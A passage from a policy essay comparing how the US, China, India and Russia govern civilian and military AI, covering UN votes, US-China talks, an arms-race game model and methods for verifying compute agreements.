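With a 20% weight, Country A's total is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6, ahead of Country B. With a 50% weight, Country B leads by one point. The two countries tie at 25%, so a small change in the weight could reverse their order. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend choosing any special weights before scoring and always reporting the standard result as well. They also warn that the steps between scores may not be equal, which makes small differences in an average even less meaningful.

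Enforcement counts for less in the standard system than the 20% suggests, because "enforceability" is only one of six criteria in its category and makes up about 3.3% of the total. That score is based only on the penalties and inspections described in the documents, and the system doesn't measure whether anyone has ever paid a fine.

Missing documents can also raise a country's score, because evaluators who can't tell whether a rule exists mark the question "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. Suppose a country scores 4 on two of three equally weighted questions and keeps the answer to the third secret. Its average is 4. If the evaluators could confirm that no rule existed, the third score would be 1 and the average would fall to 3. The government could therefore gain a point by hiding the fact that it has no rule. The system requires evaluators to report the share of questions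 they could score, but a newspaper ranking would probably leave that out.

The scores for legal force can also mislead. The paper gives the EU and South Korea a 5 for their AI laws and gives Singapore's detailed but voluntary guidance a 2. By this reasoning, Russia's new law would get a 5 and India's guidelines a 2, even though the Russian law mainly supports developers. The paper warns against using legal force as a measure of quality. The scoring system is best used to find specific gaps, such as a duty that no agency has the power to enforce.

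### Does political openness predict military restraint?

Some people expect open societies to use military AI more cautiously, because courts, journalists, legislators and companies can object. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. When the government retaliated, the company sued and won, at least temporarily. A Chinese developer would be very unlikely to sue the PLA. The Communist Party can also change its limits on military AI without defending the change in an independent court.

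But the Pentagon had another supplier within hours, so Anthropic's refusal limited the use of its own product more than it limited the armed forces. The United States and India both oppose a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, though they are far more open than China or Russia. Ukraine is much more open than Russia, yet both have rushed to put AI in drones because they are at war with each other. American policy also changed sharply between two elected presidents. These cases fit the students' view that rivalry matters more than the type of government.

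The evidence is also skewed because open countries reveal more of both their restraint and their abuses, so outsiders can't rely on counts of either. A country's openness seems to predict whether the public will learn of a broken promise better than it predicts whether the government will build a weapon. A proper test would compare many countries facing similar threats, using evidence of what their armies had issued to troops.

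### Documents, silence and American categories

Counting documents exaggerates how much regulation exists. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that have no frontier developer but still influence how AI is used. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three of four areas, which include risk assessment and incident reporting, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the 20 legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

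Researchers can also wrongly conclude that a country has no rule because they haven't found one. Schwab and colleagues record a rule as absent only after confirming that it doesn't exist, which takes more than a failed search. India's six-hour reporting rule is in a cybersecurity directive that someone searching for AI laws could easily miss. China's Data Security Law leaves the protection of military data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission. The PLA may have similar internal rules for AI that it has never published.

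So much of the literature uses American categories that they can seem neutral. The usual English definition of an autonomous weapon is sensible and close to the Pentagon's, but China's negotiators don't accept it, so the statement "China supports banning autonomous weapons" is misleading unless the writer specifies whose definition applies. Similarly, an American test for discrimination might check for bias by race and sex, while an Indian one would also need to consider caste and language. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, start from Indian law and propose a separate testing protocol for AI used in India.

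The five questions in this comparison are themselves biased toward countries that govern through published law. In 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock-market debut of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized them. Other technology companies could infer from this how far they could safely go, even where no regulation set the limit.

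## How missing information affects cooperation on AI safety

Many people who want international limits on AI see secrecy as one of the main obstacles. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments can't see enough of one another's AI programs.
2. A government that can't see a rival's program assumes the worst about it.
3. Because it assumes the worst, it races to build its own AI faster.
4. While it is racing, it refuses any limits that might slow it down.

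Better information should make agreements easier if all four steps hold, but if one fails, a government may be refusing limits for reasons that information wouldn't change.

### What governments can see

The first step is easy to overstate, because governments have information from spies, satellites and intercepted messages that the public doesn't. Morris, who documented how out of date the PLA's public textbooks are, says American classified intelligence on China remains strong and fills some of the gaps. He also warns that officials can overvalue secret information and neglect what China has published about how it thinks about war.

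Intelligence agencies also miss things. In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that China had tested a nuclear-capable weapon that circled the globe before coming down near its target. Morris notes that the weapon's sophistication surprised American intelligence officials. Military AI should be even harder to track than missiles, because a unit can install new software without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

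China's view of the United States is incomplete too. Its analysts can read most of the Pentagon's budget, but they can't see what the classified AI money buys or test the models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep internal. An analyst in Beijing who assumed the worst about those models could cite the companies' employees in support. The first step is therefore largely true for military software and unreleased models, and mostly false for open-weight models.

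### Whether they assume the worst

Writers usually cite Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, for the second step. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), he argued that leaders respond to what they believe about a rival, which may be wrong. He compared two kinds of mistake. If two countries both mainly want to be safe, each may arm to protect itself and take the other's weapons as a sign of aggression, which leaves both less safe. But if one of them is aggressive, concessions may encourage it. A government that can't tell which kind of rival it faces could make either mistake.

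Jervis also showed that people tend to fit new evidence to what they already believe. Better information might therefore help less than the argument implies. An official who expects China to attack could read a PLA request for "intelligent attack" software as confirmation, even if the software is for a training range.

The "missile gap" of the 1950s is the classic case of assuming the worst. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence predicted that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, photographs from new spy satellites had led American intelligence to cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was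 probably about four. Secrecy made the mistake possible, but Khrushchev's bluffing, an election and an air force that wanted more missiles of its own also contributed.

Researchers at CSET made a similar argument about China in a 2023 essay for Time, after the country restricted foreign access to its databases. They warned that the restrictions would strengthen analysts whose job is to plan for the worst and commentators who have little evidence for their opinions. One of their examples is Iraq's purchase of high-strength aluminum tubes, which American officials cited before the 2003 invasion as evidence of a nuclear weapons program. The researchers rely on Chinese data, so they have an interest in keeping it open, but the Iraqi case supports their argument.

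Governments that lack information can also underestimate a rival. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter found in 1974 that American forecasts during the 1960s had mostly predicted fewer missiles than the Soviet Union went on to build. The surprise over China's 2021 test also reflected an underestimate. Missing information makes mistakes more likely, but whether officials overestimate or underestimate a threat depends on what they expect and on their last mistake.

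### Morris's war games

Morris has seen people misjudge China in war games, where a "red team" of players makes China's decisions. In several games, his teammates wanted to escalate early in a conflict by attacking Japanese or Philippine civilians, or even launching a nuclear first strike on American targets. This surprised him because the PLA's textbooks and China's past behavior suggest a more calculated and defensive approach.

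He thinks the players were asking what Americans would do in China's place. This is called mirror-imaging. It differs somewhat from assuming the worst, because a player who expected Americans to be cautious would make China cautious too. The lack of new textbooks can't fully explain the players' choices, since they could have read the old ones. Morris doesn't say how many games went this way or whether any of them involved AI.

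The players might have been right. China has expanded its nuclear forces so quickly that analysts disagree about whether it might use them first, and Morris calls the textbooks "guideposts, not predictors". His observations are evidence that players guess when they lack information, and information about AI is especially scarce.

### From fear to racing, and from racing to refusal

Countries can race without fearing a rival's hidden progress. A government may want the profits and prestige of leading in AI, or it may react to a rival's public success, as the United States did to Sputnik. Correcting a mistaken belief about a rival doesn't necessarily stop a race either. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s, most of them after it knew that the Soviet Union wasn't ahead in missiles. Fear can even make a country want limits, because a country that expects to lose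 a race would gain from freezing it.

The fourth step has clear exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles and missile defenses in 1972, while they were still competing. Satellites had made this easier by letting each side count the other's silos. The same year, they signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but included no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous biological weapons program. Countries can therefore agree to limits without being able to check whether others comply, but the limits may not hold.

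### When secrecy helps

Secrecy is sometimes safer than openness, because a weak country may avoid an attack by hiding its weakness. After the invasion of Iraq, American investigators concluded that Saddam Hussein had been deliberately vague about his weapons, partly to deter Iran. But that vagueness also helped the United States make its case for invading, so whether it protected him depended on the enemy.

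Exposing a country's weakness can also provoke it. In October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defense secretary, announced that American nuclear forces were far stronger than the Soviet Union's. Some historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba the following year. China might similarly rush to fix or replace its military AI if it learned that the United States knew the systems worked badly.

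Disclosure can also help an enemy choose targets or avoid attack. If Russia published a list of the objects that its V2U drone recognizes, Ukrainian soldiers would know how to disguise their trucks. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare partly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may reveal so much that the inspected country becomes easier to attack.

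Finally, two countries may understand each other perfectly and still want different things. A simple game shows when information can and can't help.

### A game of restraint and racing

Suppose two countries each choose whether to restrain their military AI or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the first country. The second country faces the same choices and payoffs.

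| | The other country restrains | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Both countries do best if both restrain, but a country that restrains alone does worst. The right choice depends on *p*, the probability that the other country restrains. Restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be more than two-thirds.

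If the first country thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will show restraint, it races, because racing has an expected payoff of 2.6 and restraint 2.4. Both countries could reason this way and end up with 2 each, although both would have preferred the 4 they would get from mutual restraint. This is the situation in the secrecy argument.

Now suppose the first country can check what the other is doing, and the check is right 80% of the time, whether the other is restraining or racing. If the result is reassuring, the new probability of restraint is:

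(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.48 / 0.56 ≈ 86%

That is enough to make restraint the better choice. A check that is right only 55% of the time would raise the probability to 65%, just short of the two-thirds needed. The check has to be right at least four times in seven, or about 57% of the time.

The required accuracy is low because the first country was already close to trusting the other. If it had started at 30%, the check would have to be right about 82% of the time. A mediocre check might be enough for two countries on fairly good terms but useless to bitter rivals.

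Checks can also do harm. A country that starts out 70% confident that the other is restraining would restrain without any check. If a check that is right only 55% of the time then raises an alarm, the country's confidence falls to just under 66% and it starts racing. A false alarm is also more likely when both countries run checks. If both are restraining and each runs an independent check that is right 80% of the time, there is a 36% chance that at least one gets a false alarm.

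Checking whether the other country is restraining itself is not enough if their interests conflict more sharply. Suppose that racing while the other restrains is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner could dominate the loser. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, even if checks are perfect. Both would still prefer restraining together, worth 4 each, to racing together, worth 2 each, but they would need a way to punish cheating as well as detect it.

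The secrecy argument holds only if the real payoffs are like those in the first version. Governments don't publish their payoffs, but what they have signed and refused to sign gives some clues.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement didn't define control or provide any way to verify it. Both countries probably gave up little by agreeing, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision.

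*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes talks in September 2026 as the first AI dialogue between the two countries, but they had already held one in Geneva. During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the governments agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for "super intelligence", because President Trump dislikes the term AI. The close match is good evidence that the two sides agreed to the same thing.

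Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's explanation of the dialogue closely resembles the secrecy argument. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. But the same article reports that Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails in September because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which is a conflict of interest that a warning channel wouldn't resolve.

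The channel counts as "announced". A week after Bessent's speech, public statements still didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without an agreed threshold for alerts, the channel could go unused during a serious incident because each side thinks the incident isn't serious enough to report.

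Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day US Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then said it covered only "major" operations. Under the second version, a general could approve an offensive and let software choose every target in it. Outsiders would need a published text to know which version is right, because the interview gives only one side's account.

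The United States also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips that week. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the Shenzhen meeting, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. Xi gives up less by taking this position than it might seem, because coordination could also slow the country that is ahead.

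### Summits on military AI

The main international meetings on military AI are the REAIM summits (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each produced a non-binding document.

| Summit | United States | China | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse | Not invited |
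| A Coruña, February 2026 | Attended, did not endorse | Attended, did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

About 60 countries endorsed each of the first two documents, but only 35 of the 85 countries at A Coruña endorsed the third. The Dutch defense minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said there that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but didn't want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. The Netherlands endorsed the document anyway. Fear of what rivals may be hiding is a weak reason to refuse, because none of the documents was binding and a country could endorse one without giving up any weapon.

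### Votes and talks at the United Nations

UN votes are better evidence than summits because nearly every country takes part. The table uses the United Nations' record of a 2023 committee vote on autonomous weapons and its summary of the full Assembly's votes in 2025, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The summary names only some of the countries, so a few entries in the table are incomplete.

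| Resolution | Total (for–against–abstaining) | United States | China | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | For | Abstained | Against | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | For, or did not vote | Against |
| Military AI, 2025 | 167–5–5 | Against | For, or did not vote | For, or did not vote | Against |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 118–9–44 | Against | Not against | Not against | Against |

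The 2025 resolution on military AI mainly called for more discussion, including informal meetings in Geneva. The United States, which had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, objected that the text might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The American delegation objected to the idea of international rules, not to the risk that other countries might secretly break them.

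A vote against the nuclear resolution is poor evidence that a country wants AI to make nuclear decisions. The resolution demanded human control over nuclear command systems, and the United States voted against it a year after agreeing with China on human control of nuclear decisions. Britain and France also voted against it, although they and the United States had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their own nuclear weapons.

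Talks on a treaty about autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so one country can block a decision. In September 2026 the convention's 128 members agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Lex International, which funds work on the issue, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of treaty negotiations. Lex International supports a treaty, but Human Rights Watch (2024) had already said that the same four countries exploited the consensus rule, and the votes are broadly consistent with their opposition.

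The members met again in Geneva from 16 to 21 November to decide whether to start negotiating. Nearly 100 countries wanted talks on a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026), but the United States and Russia opposed them. Russia blocked the formal opening in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, so discussions were informal all week. After an all-night session, members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, that Russia also had the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" removed.

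Russia's interests explain its position on a treaty better than missing information does. A country that wanted a treaty but feared cheating would have reason to ask for strong inspections. Russia instead disputed whether there should be a treaty at all, while using drones in Ukraine that a treaty might restrict.

### Civilian summits and safety institutes

The summits on civilian AI began with a focus on safety and have since become broader.

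| Summit | United States | China | India | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not invited |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Attended, did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Attended, refused to sign | Signed | Signed, as co-chair | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed, as host | Reportedly signed |

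The Delhi declaration had more than 80 signatories, including the United States and China, but it may have attracted so many because it required little of them. It was voluntary and put much more emphasis on sharing the benefits of AI than on limiting its dangers.

Several governments have also set up institutes to test advanced models, and in November 2024 these institutes formed an international network. Its founding members included the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, but not China, India or Russia. China created its own association of safety researchers in 2025. The network could share testing methods and perhaps warnings about dangerous models, so leaving China out creates an information gap even without secrecy. The founders were mostly American allies and partners, and they may have worried that China would exploit what it learned about weaknesses in their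 models.

Democracies also disagree about institutions. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that on 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, over objections from the United States and the European Union. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft excluded military uses, so fear of hidden weapons is unlikely to explain the division.

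### Whether secrecy or interest explains the record

American positions on limiting military AI changed with the president, which suggests that secrecy is not the main reason for refusing limits. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM documents and voted for the UN resolutions of 2023 and 2024, then reversed itself after Trump took office in January 2025. If secrecy were the main reason, positions should change when countries learn more or less about their rivals, but China's military AI was hard to see both before and after the reversal.

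The secrecy argument also predicts that China will accept limits more readily than the United States, because China can see more of its rival's program. The UN votes partly fit this, since China abstained on or otherwise didn't oppose the texts that the United States voted against. But the narrow ban on autonomous weapons that China supports would hardly restrict China itself. China also refused to endorse the last two REAIM documents, even though American budgets and policies were still public.

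India's votes on the autonomous weapons resolution are hard to explain by either its rivals' secrecy or its own interests. It voted against the resolution in 2023 but not in 2025, though neither factor changed much in between. India considers a treaty premature, which would make sense for a country that is still developing these weapons and has armed rivals in China and Pakistan, whether or not it could see what they were building.

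However, interest and fear can be hard to separate. American officials may want to stay ahead partly because they doubt that China would ever hold back, and they might doubt it less if they could check. The agreements these countries did sign have almost no means of checking compliance. That could be because the countries couldn't see enough to trust a stricter agreement, or because they didn't want one.

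Self-interest seems the better explanation for Russia's refusals and for the change in American policy. China's motives are harder to judge, because it calls for cooperation on safety but hasn't had to choose between a serious limit and a system it wants. Offering China a limit on military AI that applied equally to the United States, with inspections on both sides, would be a much better test than another declaration. No government has publicly made such an offer.

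## Ways to check what another country is doing with AI

An offer of mutual inspections would mean little unless inspectors could reliably check compliance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an ideal check as one that shows a country is following the rules without revealing either side's most important secrets. Few real methods do both. The table lists seven methods, ordered roughly from those that need no permission to those that need a treaty.

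| Measure | What it observes | What it misses | Secrets the inspected country gives up | Tried with China, India or Russia? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating public sources | Plans, purchases, official doctrine | Anything unpublished | None | All three |
| Testing open-weight models | What a released model can do | Unreleased models, and who uses the released ones | None | China often, India and Russia rarely |
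| Satellite and energy data | Large data centers | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips compute | Location and rough size of sites | Mainly China |
| Hotlines and notifications | What a government chooses to report | Everything else | That an incident happened | Military hotlines with all three; an AI channel with China is only announced |
| Joint testing | How a submitted model behaves | Models nobody submits | Access to the model | No; the United States and China plan to compare methods |
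| Declarations of compute | Number and location of chips | Undeclared chips | National capacity | Not for AI |
| Inspections and chip-based checks | What declared chips were doing | Hidden sites | Possibly code, data and model weights | Not for AI; nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked in all three |

### Checks that need no permission

The cheapest measure is to read what other governments publish. Morris wants Congress to revive the CIA's old public translation service and move it to the Library of Congress. To limit copyright problems, the library could publish translated excerpts and summaries instead of whole works. He argues that commercial databases can't replace the service because many researchers can't afford them and the companies have little reason to collect obscure Chinese military journals. He calls the plan relatively cheap but gives no budget. He would also limit access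 to vetted users from public universities, nonprofits and established think tanks. That restriction is hard to reconcile with his hope that journalists and foreign partners could use the translations to check claims.

Wider monitoring might also lead China to close more sources, an objection that Morris doesn't address. American studies reportedly helped prompt China's earlier data restrictions, and an official translation service would show Beijing which publications Washington finds useful. The risk depends on the source, since the PLA would lose suppliers if it stopped publishing requests for proposal but would lose little by withdrawing a specialist journal. The library could save copies and delay translations from the sources most likely to be closed. Reviving the service would still be worthwhile, since China has already closed many sources without it, but the library should expect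 to lose access to some of the sources it translates.

Testing an open-weight model reveals only what its developer has already released. Testers can also adapt the model to a task, as a PLA unit might. If they trained Qwen on public photographs of ships and it still confused destroyers with ferries, that would weaken a claim that the PLA uses Qwen to find destroyers, but it wouldn't refute it, because the PLA has better photographs.

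Satellites can find large data centers, mainly by their cooling equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that this works mostly for sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for up to 10,000 H100 chips. The cooling units for 1,000 chips look like those on a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of an image classifier, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

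Sites too small to identify in satellite images could still train a capable AI model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, so 1,000 similar chips could repeat the run in about four months. A government could also disguise a larger site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building would be easier than hiding it under the sea, where repairs are very difficult.

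Electricity records have similar limits, because a steady 10-megawatt load could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a chemical plant, and foreign governments usually need the utility's help to see the records. Documents can fill some of the gaps. In 2025 Bloomberg found Chinese investment approvals and company filings that described plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips at data centers in China's western deserts. Satellite images could confirm that the buildings exist, but not that the companies obtained the chips.

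### Checks that need some cooperation

A hotline between two countries helps only if they use it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. The two armies have a hotline, but Pakistan complained that India hadn't warned it immediately, and India didn't publicly acknowledge the accident until two days later. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

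The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, in addition to the planned channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that China's one-page statement gave few details. Such an agreement is a confidence-building measure, a step that lowers the risk of misreading another state but does not limit its weapons. It requires them to reveal few secrets, but each government still decides what the other learns.

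The two governments could also exchange testing methods, as they plan to, without showing each other any models. Joint testing would require a developer to provide access to its model and the testers to reveal some of their questions, which the developer could then use for training. Other countries' institutes have shown that joint testing is practical. In 2025, several tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Telugu, although neither China nor India took part.

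A declaration of compute would list a country's AI chips and their locations. India already exchanges similar lists of nuclear installations with Pakistan. The two countries have done this every January since 1992, despite repeated crises, but neither inspects the other's sites.

Sales records could provide a rough check on a country's declaration of how many AI chips it has. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. If China declared one million, the difference of 120,000 could be an error in the estimate, or it could be real chips, enough for an enormous hidden data center.

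A declaration can also be accurate but incomplete. In September 2017, international inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared, about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Britain blamed Russia, but Russia denied responsibility.

### How inspectors could check a large training run

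Suppose two countries agree to limit the size of training runs. Inspectors would need to know what the chips in each declared data center were doing, but no company would let them copy its models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose several ways around this problem. One version, combined with a recording device designed by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would work as follows:

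1. The operator declares every large job and stores its code, data and regular snapshots of the model.
2. Devices on the cables entering and leaving the data center compute a hash of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data change but doesn't reveal them. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator can watch the line to confirm that nothing else gets through.
3. Inspectors choose some records at random. The operator sends the original data to a "trusted cluster", a small data center that both sides guard.
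4. Computers there check the data against the hashes. They also re-run short pieces of the declared training to see whether one snapshot really leads to the next.
5. Sensors measure the electricity that the chips use, and software checks whether the declared jobs account for all of it.
6. Inspectors learn whether the records match, without seeing the model.

Random checks can be an effective way to detect false records. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who falsified 0.1% of the records, but only a 27% chance if the operator falsified 0.01%.

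Re-running the work is difficult because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. Inspectors have to accept small discrepancies, and an operator might hide false results within that margin. An operator could also invent snapshots of a training run that never happened, to hide that the chips were training something else. Baker and colleagues think further tests could expose this, but those tests still need work.

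The recording device can't detect a secret training run directly. It is meant to stop the results from leaving over the network unnoticed, so guards would still have to stop anyone from carrying them out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far they have published only a design.

In a small test of these sensors, reported in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the current for 23.4 hours. He trained a detector on permitted work, such as answering chatbot requests, to flag anything unfamiliar. It caught all 188 hidden training sessions, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

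But an operator could sabotage the recordings that define normal activity for the detector. In one of Kimpson's tests, adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold stopped the detector from catching one kind of hidden training. The detector raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would have had no warning. The tests also used a tiny model, and the simulated cheater didn't adapt its tactics to the detector.

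When many chips are involved, small measurement errors can leave a lot of computing unaccounted for. If inspectors can account for only 90% of the work done by 10,000 chips, the rest equals the work of 1,000 chips running full time, enough to train another model like DeepSeek V3. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend external sensors mainly for agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

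Checks built into the chips could be more precise, but each country would have to trust chips that the other might have designed or altered. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied. American inspectors would have similar doubts about Huawei's chips. Older chips may also be too insecure for such checks, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

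Inspectors could also interview staff or encourage whistleblowers, which needs little new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people for their work on GPT-4, and it is hard to keep a secret among that many. But a Chinese or Russian engineer would take a much greater risk by talking to foreign inspectors, and companies need fewer people as AI does more of the work.

None of these methods has been part of an AI agreement with China, India or Russia. The time available for checking may also shrink as computing power grows. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause in which compute doubles every six months. A country that secretly resumed work at the start would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but two years later it would need less than six. With the monitoring costs Gan assumes, both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for only about 19 months.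 Halving those costs would extend this to nearly 32. His numbers are illustrative, and his costs don't include the secrets that inspections might expose, so the true period could be shorter.

### A missile treaty and a germ treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can accept intrusive inspections. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each had inspectors stationed outside one of the other's missile plants.

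The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the SS-20 missile but permitted the SS-25, which was hard to distinguish from it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors used radiation detectors to tell the missiles apart without opening them. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so they gave off different patterns of neutrons. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States left the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a new banned missile.

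The 1972 ban on biological weapons, which had no inspections, failed to stop a secret Soviet program. Other countries could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. In 1979, anthrax from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Countries later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose commercial and defense secrets without reliably catching cheats.

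Large training runs, like missiles, require expensive equipment from a few suppliers. For example, three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory for frontier AI chips, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. China's efforts to make its own chips could make this harder. Military software is harder to check because, as in biology, the same equipment can serve a permitted or a forbidden purpose and a small team can hide its work.

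Inspections aren't always necessary. *AI and Arms Control*, a CNAS report, counts the ban on permanently blinding lasers as a success, though it has no inspection system. But armies may have little need for such lasers. They have much more use for drones that can attack after losing their radio link.

### Why drone software is harder to inspect

AI software is harder to check than a missile such as the Soviet SS-20, which weighed about 37 tonnes. The smaller versions of the image-recognition program YOLOv5 take up less than 20 megabytes, and a soldier could install one in seconds. Two physically identical drones could therefore follow different rules, with one waiting for an operator's command and the other attacking any truck it recognized. The physicist Jürgen Altmann points out in Lawfare that an army could pass an inspection and then upload different software. He adds that armies would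 consider inspecting the code much too intrusive.

One alternative is to regulate features that inspectors can see. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) suggest limits on the size, weight or payload of AI-enabled systems. Inspectors could check a payload limit with a scale, but the limit would restrict remotely piloted drones just as much as autonomous ones.

CSET's *AI Verification* proposes checking which parts of a weapon its AI chips control. If a chip handles navigation but has no connection to the system that selects or fires at targets, inspectors may not need to read all the code. Anti-tamper technology could then help keep the approved software in place. This would work best on large weapons with separate computers for separate jobs. It would work less well on a cheap drone, which may use one computer for everything and attacks by steering into its target.

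In a 2018 paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), Altmann and Mark Gubrud instead proposed a tamper-proof system that could show, after an attack, whether a person had directly controlled it. Kallenborn (2025) also favors checking afterward and draws on drone forensics. Both methods could expose a violation, but only after an attack that might have killed someone. An army could also keep records for its declared drones and secretly use others.

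### What the checks could establish about one drone

Suppose a government says its new attack drone cannot choose its own target. The table shows how far each measure could test that claim.

| Measure | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Translated manuals and tenders | The army asked for a drone whose operator picks the target | Whether the delivered software works that way |
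| Testing an open-weight model | A program reportedly found on the drone can recognize vehicles | Which version the drone runs, and what it controls |
| Satellite images | Where the army stores or tests the drones | How they select targets |
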